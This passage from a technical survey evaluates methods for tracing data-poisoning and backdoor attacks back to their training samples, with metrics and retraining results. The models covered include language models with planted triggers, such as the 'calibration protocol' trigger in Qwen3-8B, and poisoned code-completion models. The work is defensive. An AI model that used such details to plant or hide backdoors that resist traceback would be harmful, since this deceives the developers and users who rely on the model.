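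Similarity of penultimate features found 98.5% of the relevant images. EK-FAC influence scores found 5.8%, and random choice found 1.1%, about the rate expected if the candidates came from a single class. The influence score often ranked one relevant image near the top but missed most of the others. Tailor and colleagues also tested their own score, which measures how much less certain the model would become without a whole group of samples, and it found all 50.

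PIFC-CLD's first step is nearly the same as this similarity ranking, so the result is better evidence for using PIFC-CLD against backdoors than anything in the PIFC-CLD paper, which tested only a triggerless attack. An investigator who knew that the class contained 50 poisoned images could have flagged the nearest 50 without k-means, but a real investigator wouldn't know that number. The attack also used a visible trigger, and images with such triggers usually separate well from clean images in feature space.

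To compare whole rankings without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. They move down the ranking one sample at a time, calculate precision and recall at each point, and measure the area under the resulting curve. One common version averages the precision at each position where a poisoned sample appears:

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \frac{1}{P} \sum_{k \,:\, \text{sample } k \text{ is poisoned}} \text{precision}(k) ,$$

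where $P$ is the number of poisoned samples and $\text{precision}(k)$ is the poisoned share of the top $k$. If there are two poisoned samples and they come first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the score is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random one scores roughly the poisoned share of the data, so 0.5 is a good score if 10% of the samples are poisoned. This makes AUPRC stricter than the AUC used for screening methods, where random ranking scores 0.5 however rare the poison is. Δ-Influence, for example, had an AUC of 0.95 for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a precision of only 17.6%.

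Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025) used AUPRC to test RepT, a ranking method for language models. RepT describes each training example by two vectors from one layer of the model. One is the internal representation of the prompt's last token, which should summarise what the model was asked. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation of the response's first token. This gradient captures how the representation would have to change to produce that response. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined vectors and that of the bad output.

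The backdoor test used three models fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which began with the trigger "TY" and had a response with altered sentiment. Given a triggered prompt, RepT ranked the training examples with an AUPRC that rounded to 1.000 on all three models, and at least 99.7% of its top 250 examples were poisoned. The influence-based methods scored between 0.04 and 0.11, which is close to guessing.

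RepT also takes little computation. For a seven-billion-parameter model trained by updating every parameter, it took less than half an hour, while LESS, one of the better gradient-based methods in the tests, took 140 hours.

However, this test can't show whether a method finds the examples that cause the backdoor or just those that contain the trigger. Every training example that began with "TY" was poisoned, so a method that searched for "TY" would also have scored perfectly. The team's test with false facts has a similar limitation. They taught the models to confuse silver with sodium, using 100 false examples among 900 general instructions. Few of the general instructions probably mentioned silver, so a method could do well just by finding examples on the same topic.

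### Sharing a trigger without causing the error

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with RepT, describes a harder test in which half of the training examples with the trigger were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the heading "Review Set" or "Practice Set", and some ended with a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. This note was the trigger, but led to a wrong answer only under a "Review Set" heading. The training data had 500 poisoned examples, 500 harmless ones with the trigger under a "Practice Set" heading and the correct answer, and 4,000 with no trigger.

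The backdoor worked on 80.9% of triggered "Review Set" questions. The model still answered about 95% of triggered "Practice Set" questions correctly, so the trigger alone was usually not enough to activate the backdoor.

The team ranked the examples by feature similarity and by several influence scores. The version of TracIn in these tests measures how training on each example changes a chosen aspect of the model's behaviour, such as the answer logit (the raw score the model gives to the wrong answer before converting scores into probabilities) or the average loss over the whole response. The team then removed the top 500 examples in each ranking and retrained the model.

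| Ranking | AUPRC | Harmless triggered examples in the top 500 | Attack success after removing the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.105 | 10.2% | 80.9% |
| Feature similarity | 0.492 | 21.2% | 56.8% |
| TracIn, whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 0.1% | 5.3% |

Feature similarity was much better than random selection overall, but it selected about twice as many harmless triggered examples. An honest supplier of "Practice Set" questions would have faced about 106 false accusations. The harmless examples were not responsible for the backdoor, since the attack still succeeded 81.1% of the time after the team removed all 500 of them.

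TracIn with the answer logit made almost none of these mistakes. About 84% of its top 500 examples were poisoned, and removing those 500 cut the attack's success rate almost as much as removing every poisoned example, which reduced it to 5.0%. The version that used the whole response did worse, probably because the poisoned responses had a correct explanation and only the final answer was wrong, so averaging over the full response diluted the answer's contribution to the score.

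Similarity makes this mistake because it ignores what the model learned from an example. Imagine one training step that changes only the weights of a classifier's final layer. Training on sample $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the misclassified input's score for the wrong answer $c$ by

$$\eta \, \big( \mathbb{1}\{y_i = c\} - p_c(x_i) \big) \; \phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_t) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_c(x_i)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to $c$ for the training sample. The last factor is the similarity between the two feature vectors, and the bracket is the part that a similarity ranking leaves out. Suppose a poisoned and a harmless sample are equally similar to the misclassified input, and the model gives $c$ a probability of 30% for both. The bracket is $+0.7$ for the poisoned sample and $-0.3$ for the harmless one. Training on the harmless sample therefore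 makes the error less likely, even though both samples get the same similarity score.

In another experiment that supports this explanation, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science examples, 500 of which had wrong answers. Plain similarity had an AUPRC of 0.100 at finding the wrong answers, no better than guessing. Adding information about what the model learned from each example and which behaviour it was supposed to explain raised this to 0.984, while adding only one of the two didn't help enough. RepT's gradient may provide some of the same information, but the published tests of RepT didn't include harmless examples with the trigger.

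The problem should be smaller for an image classifier if the investigator searches only the predicted class. Every sample in that pool has the label $c$, so the bracket is never negative, and the search excludes harmless triggered images with other labels. Clean images of the target class can still rank highly. For example, in a face-recognition attack that uses glasses as the trigger, the target person might own a similar pair. Clean photographs of that person wearing them would rank highly and could even contribute to the error.

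The advantage of influence scores over similarity on Qwen also did not hold for every model. On Gemma-2-9B, TracIn with the answer logit again scored much higher, at 0.855 to 0.258. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49.0% of the time, similarity scored higher, at 0.626 to 0.464. TracIn also put harmless triggered examples in its top 500 slightly more often there, at 18.9% against 15.3%. Similarity's results varied widely between training runs. On Qwen, the average and spread of the attack's success rate after removal imply that removing the top 500 mostly stopped the attack in one run and failed in the other two.

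The other gradient-based scores reached an AUPRC of only about 0.2 on Qwen, even with the answer logit. One of them uses the same product of gradients as TracIn but doesn't sum it over several checkpoints. Li and colleagues don't measure the effect of the checkpoints separately, but it is probably large. Once the model has learned the poisoned examples, their gradients become very small, while those from earlier checkpoints may still be useful. An owner who kept only the finished model couldn't calculate TracIn, the score that worked best.

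The investigator also needs the exact input that caused the error. When the team removed the trigger from the question but still asked which examples supported the wrong answer, TracIn's AUPRC on Qwen fell from 0.872 to 0.308. The similarity ranking's AUPRC fell from 0.492 to 0.075, slightly worse than a random ranking's.

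## What precision, recall and F1 measure in traceback

Two methods with a reported recall of 95% may have found very different shares of the poison. The formulas for precision, recall and F1 are standard, but researchers choose which samples to count and how to combine the results of many tracebacks. These choices can move a score from 5% to 95% even when a method flags the same samples.

### How the candidate pool limits recall

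A method can only accuse samples in its candidate pool. If the pool holds the $k$ samples nearest to the misclassified input, and the training set has $P$ poisoned samples, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{P} \le \frac{k}{P} .$$

With 25 neighbours and 500 poisoned images, recall can't exceed 5%. F1 can't exceed $2k/(k+P)$, or about 9.5%, even if every accusation is correct.

Abomakhleb and colleagues report 95% recall for PIFC-CLD with 25 neighbours. If their 10% poison ratio means 500 images in a full CIFAR-10 class, they must have used a different denominator or a different algorithm. They may have counted only the poisoned images among the 25 neighbours, or clustered the whole class, as their pseudocode does. (The ceiling disappears if they used a small training set with only five or ten poisoned images.)

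Splitting recall into two factors would remove the ambiguity. With $P_{\text{pool}}$ as the number of poisoned samples in the pool,

$$\frac{TP}{P} = \frac{P_{\text{pool}}}{P} \times \frac{TP}{P_{\text{pool}}} .$$

Recall over the training set is the share of poisoned examples that enter the pool multiplied by the share of those that the method flags. Suppose the training set contains 500 poisoned examples and the pool holds 25 neighbours, all poisoned. If the method flags 24 of them, it finds 96% of the poison in the pool, but recall over the training set is only 4.8%.

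The same limit applies to CodeTracer, the method that *Beware What You Autocomplete* proposes for code-completion models. CodeTracer retrieves the 500 training files most similar to a malicious completion, then asks a language model whether each contains the same unsafe code. The main tests used 20 poisoned files, or 140 for one attack, so 500 candidates were enough. The team also tested that attack with up to 2,240 poisoned files, where a pool of 500 would limit recall to 22%. The paper reports that accuracy stayed high, so the team presumably enlarged the pool or measured something other than recall.

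Requiring a method to flag a fixed number of texts can also limit its precision. *AttnTrace* (2025) traces a language model's output to texts in its prompt, and measures precision over a set number of flagged texts. If a method must flag five texts and only two in the prompt are malicious, its precision can't exceed 40%.

The pool also affects comparisons between methods. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels without altering the training images. In one version, a faint wave pattern then makes the model classify dogs as cats. They tested SPECTRE, a more robust relative of Spectral Signatures, by removing the 2,728 images with the highest scores. Recall was 23.3% and precision about 13% when they chose these images from the whole training set, compared with 80.5% and about 44% when they chose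 the same number from the "cat" class alone.

Dey and Islam note that an investigator would know which class to search, unlike someone screening the data. The higher score is therefore fair for traceback, provided that rival methods also search only that class.

### When poison is rare

Suppose a class has 5,000 samples, five of them poisoned, and a method flags a cluster of 2,000 that contains all five. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 0.25% and its F1 is about 0.5%. A method that flagged nothing would find no poison but would still have an accuracy of 99.9%, because it would classify 4,995 of the 5,000 samples correctly.

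Real tests have produced similar results. Li and colleagues, who developed Δ-Influence, ran Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10 with 500 images that carried a faint trigger across the whole picture. The method found 99.1% of them with a precision of 2.2%, so it flagged about 22,500 images, or 45% of the training set.

Accuracy can also rank methods in the wrong order. The table shows results from *Beware What You Autocomplete* for one attack, with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The numbers of poisoned files and the precision figures follow from the published error rates. All-at-Once is a simple method that shows a language model all the candidates together.

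| Method | Poisoned files found | Clean files accused | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing nobody | 0 | 0 | 99.98% | Undefined |
| All-at-Once | 2.8 | 15 | 99.96% | 16% |
| CodeTracer | 19.8 | 40 | 99.95% | 33% |
| Poison Forensics | 7.4 | 163 | 99.78% | 4% |

CodeTracer found almost all of the poisoned samples, but its accuracy is slightly lower than that of a method that missed 86% of them, and labeling every sample as clean gives the highest accuracy.

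The false-positive rate is also misleading here. The paper reports CodeTracer's rate as 0.00, rounded from 40 out of 80,000. But those 40 wrongly flagged files are twice the number of poisoned files, so about two-thirds of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean. The rate would have been low in any case, because the pool held only 500 candidates and flagging all of them would have given a false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

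Precision depends on how common the poison is, even if the method's error rates stay the same. With $\pi$ as the poisoned share of the data, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} .$$

At CodeTracer's error rates ($r = 0.99$, $f = 0.0005$), precision is 33% when 20 files in about 80,000 are poisoned. If 1% of the files were poisoned, it would be 95%. A precision score from a test with 10% poison is therefore a poor guide to precision against an attack that uses five images.

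F1 avoids the problem with accuracy because it excludes the clean samples that a method correctly leaves alone. But it weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the owner's purpose. In one ablation, Li and colleagues altered the image but not the label. Against the faint trigger on CIFAR-10, this version had 28.9% precision and 26.4% recall, for an F1 of about 28%. The full method had 13.3% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of about 23%. The image-only version has the higher F1, but it missed almost three-quarters of the poison, and this attack stops only after the owner removes nearly all of it.

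### Which poisoned samples matter

Recall usually gives every poisoned sample equal weight, but some contribute almost nothing to the error. Shan and colleagues suspected this when Poison Forensics found 97.1% of the poisoned photographs in their eyeglasses attack, a lower share than in their other dirty-label attacks. When they removed the missed photographs and reran the attack, its success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points on average, compared with 1.02 points when they removed the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

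So the missed photographs seem to have been mostly ineffective, which would mean that recall understates the share of effective poison the method found. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the missed 2.9% amounts to only about two photographs per attack (10% of the 762 training photographs were poisoned). The paper also gives no spread for either average, and a difference of one percentage point could easily come from random variation between training runs.

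In triggerless attacks, Poison Forensics missed less of the poison when the attacker could change each pixel more. For Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, attack success rose alongside recall, while precision stayed at 98.4% or higher:

| Largest pixel change | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.03 | 96.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| 0.09 | 99.4% | 97.6% |

Recall rises with the attack's success rate, possibly because the method mainly misses ineffective poison. But a larger change to the poisoned images could also make them easier to separate from clean ones, even if it doesn't make them more effective. Removing the missed images, as in the eyeglasses test, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

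Whether ineffective poison should count depends on what the owner wants. Leaving it in the training set does little harm if the owner only wants to repair the model, but an owner who wants to identify everyone who took part in the attack needs to find it, because the suppliers who planted it also took part.

Scores also depend on whether a study counts planted samples that didn't cause the error as correct answers. Shan and colleagues let attackers add decoys, which are altered clean samples that don't contribute to the error. If the team counted flagged decoys as false positives, some of the fall in precision came from flagging samples that an attacker had really planted. In one test, *Beware What You Autocomplete* uses a training set poisoned by four attacks, only one of which causes the malicious completion, and counts only that attack's files as correct answers. This suits a method meant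 to explain one error.

### Averages over many tracebacks

Researchers usually report an average over many misclassified inputs, but an average F1 can be calculated in more than one way. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, distinguish "averaged F1", the mean of the separate F1 scores, from "F1 of averages", which is calculated from the mean precision and mean recall. They show that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged over classes, but the same algebra applies to tracebacks.

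For example, suppose half of the tracebacks flag only one of thousands of poisoned samples, so precision is 100% and recall is close to zero. The other half flag the whole training set, so recall is 100% and precision is close to zero. Mean precision and mean recall are both about 50%, which gives an F1 of about 50%. But each traceback's F1 is close to zero, so the average F1 is too. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes the F1 of averages as harder to interpret because it combines the precision of one case with the recall of another.

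The PIFC-CLD abstract reports a precision of 99%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 96%, but that precision and recall should give an F1 of 97%. Averaging the F1 scores of individual tracebacks could explain the difference, because an averaged F1 can be lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and recall, though never higher. Suppose nine out of ten tracebacks are perfect, and the tenth has a precision of 90% and a recall of 50%. Mean precision is then 99% and mean recall is 95%, as in the abstract. The tenth traceback has an F1 of about 64%, so the averaged F1 is 96.4%. Abomakhleb and colleagues don't specify which average they used, and rounding could also explain the difference.

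Average precision and recall can hide cases in which the method chose the wrong cluster. If PIFC-CLD identified exactly the poisoned data in 97 of 100 tracebacks and chose a completely clean cluster in the other three, both averages would be 97%. A method that made a few small errors in every traceback could have the same averages. The model's owner would much prefer the second method, because with the first there is a 3% chance that all the flagged data is clean.

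An average over more tracebacks can include more such failures and still be high. With 30 misclassified images, one completely wrong cluster would reduce average precision to 96.7% at most, so a 99% average would rule it out. With 300 images, a 99% average could include three completely wrong clusters. Abomakhleb and colleagues used up to 30 images for each pair of classes, but don't give the number of pairs.

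The scores also depend on whether each traceback or each flagged sample gets equal weight. Suppose 99 tracebacks each flag five poisoned samples and no clean ones, while another flags 2,000 samples, all clean. The average precision per traceback is 99%, which describes a typical investigation. Pooling all the flagged samples gives a precision of about 20% (495 of 2,495), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged sample is poisoned.

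Reporting the spread should reveal such failures, but only if the reader knows what it measures. Shan and colleagues report a recall of 96.8% ± 0.2% for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, and describe the second number as a standard deviation over 1,000 misclassifications. Each attack had five poisoned images, so the recall of a single traceback can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The smallest spread consistent with the average occurs if 16% of tracebacks miss one image and the rest miss none. The standard deviation is then

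$$0.2 \times \sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84} \approx 0.073 ,$$

or 7.3 percentage points. Dividing by $\sqrt{1000}$ gives 0.23 points, close to the published number. The ± is therefore probably the standard error, which shows how precisely the team measured the average. It doesn't show how much one traceback differs from another.

### Retraining without the accused samples

Removing the flagged samples and retraining the model tests whether the error depended on those samples, which precision and recall don't measure. Li and colleagues stopped the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 after finding only 19.4% of its poison, a result that would count as a failure if judged by recall alone.

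Dey and Islam show how far detection scores can diverge from the result of retraining. For each of five methods, they removed the 2,728 images that the method ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model on the rest. Before any removal, the attack made the model classify 94.7% of dog images containing the trigger as cats.

| Method | AUC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
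| Similarity to neighbours | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Neighbours' labels | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Distance from class averages, outliers trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Distance from class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |

The two methods with the lowest AUC worked best. AUC covers the whole ranking, while removal affects only the top of it. AUPRC, which gives more weight to the top, matched performance better but still ranked some methods in the wrong order.

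Finding more of the poison doesn't always do much to reduce attack success. When the attacker chose labels to evade one of the methods, that method caught 28.4% of the changed labels, while another caught 45.0%. After retraining, attack success was 24.2% and 22.2% respectively, a difference too small to confirm with three training runs.

Attack success after retraining is an incomplete measure because a method could stop the attack by removing every image in the class. The owner also needs to know how much clean data the method removed. In the version of the attack that makes the model classify trucks as deer, SPECTRE reduced attack success from 99.7% to about 1% by removing 10,000 images, of which about 8,555 were clean.

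The attack success rate may not fall to zero even if the method finds all the poison. A model that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because the two classes look similar. For trucks and deer, the rate was 0.1%. An attack success rate of 6% after removing the poison would therefore be excellent for dogs and cats but poor for trucks and deer.

A triggerless attack usually targets a single image, and whether the model misclassifies it can change by chance from one training run to the next. The owner should therefore retrain several times without the accused samples and several times with all the data. It would also help to retrain several times with the same number of random samples removed from the predicted class instead. If the error disappears equally often in all three cases, its disappearance is no evidence against the accused samples.

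### What a comparable result needs

Some missing details would be easy to add. The table compares what the papers on four methods provide in their main experiments.

| Information | PIFC-CLD | Poison Forensics | CodeTracer | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator for recall | Unclear | All poison responsible for the error | All poisoned files | All poisoned images |
| Amount of poison | "10%" and "20%", basis unclear | 0.01% to 10% of the data | 20 or 140 files | 125 to 500 images |
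| Tracebacks | Up to 30 per class pair | 1,000 per attack | 100 malicious completions per test, repeated ten times | One misclassified input, three random seeds |
| Spread | None | Probably standard error | None | None |
| Errors without poisoning | None | 2,500, no accusations | Excluded | None |
| Attack success after removing the accused samples | Not given | Not given | 3% or less | Below 5% |

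A results table needs a separate row for errors without poisoning because the usual scores can't describe them. If there is no poison, recall is undefined, and precision is zero whenever the method flags any samples. Leaving these errors out can make a method look far more reliable than it would be in use. Suppose poisoning causes one in ten of the errors that an owner investigates, and the method always flags 25 samples. Even with 99% precision on the poisoned cases, only about 10% of all the samples it flags will be poisoned.

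The most useful addition would be the raw counts for each traceback: how many poisoned samples the training set and the candidate pool contained, and how many poisoned and clean samples the method flagged. Readers could then calculate whichever average they need and see the cases where the method selected the wrong cluster. *Beware What You Autocomplete* reports some of these counts, including the number of clean files each method flagged, so readers can tell that a false-positive rate of 0.00 came with a precision of 33%.
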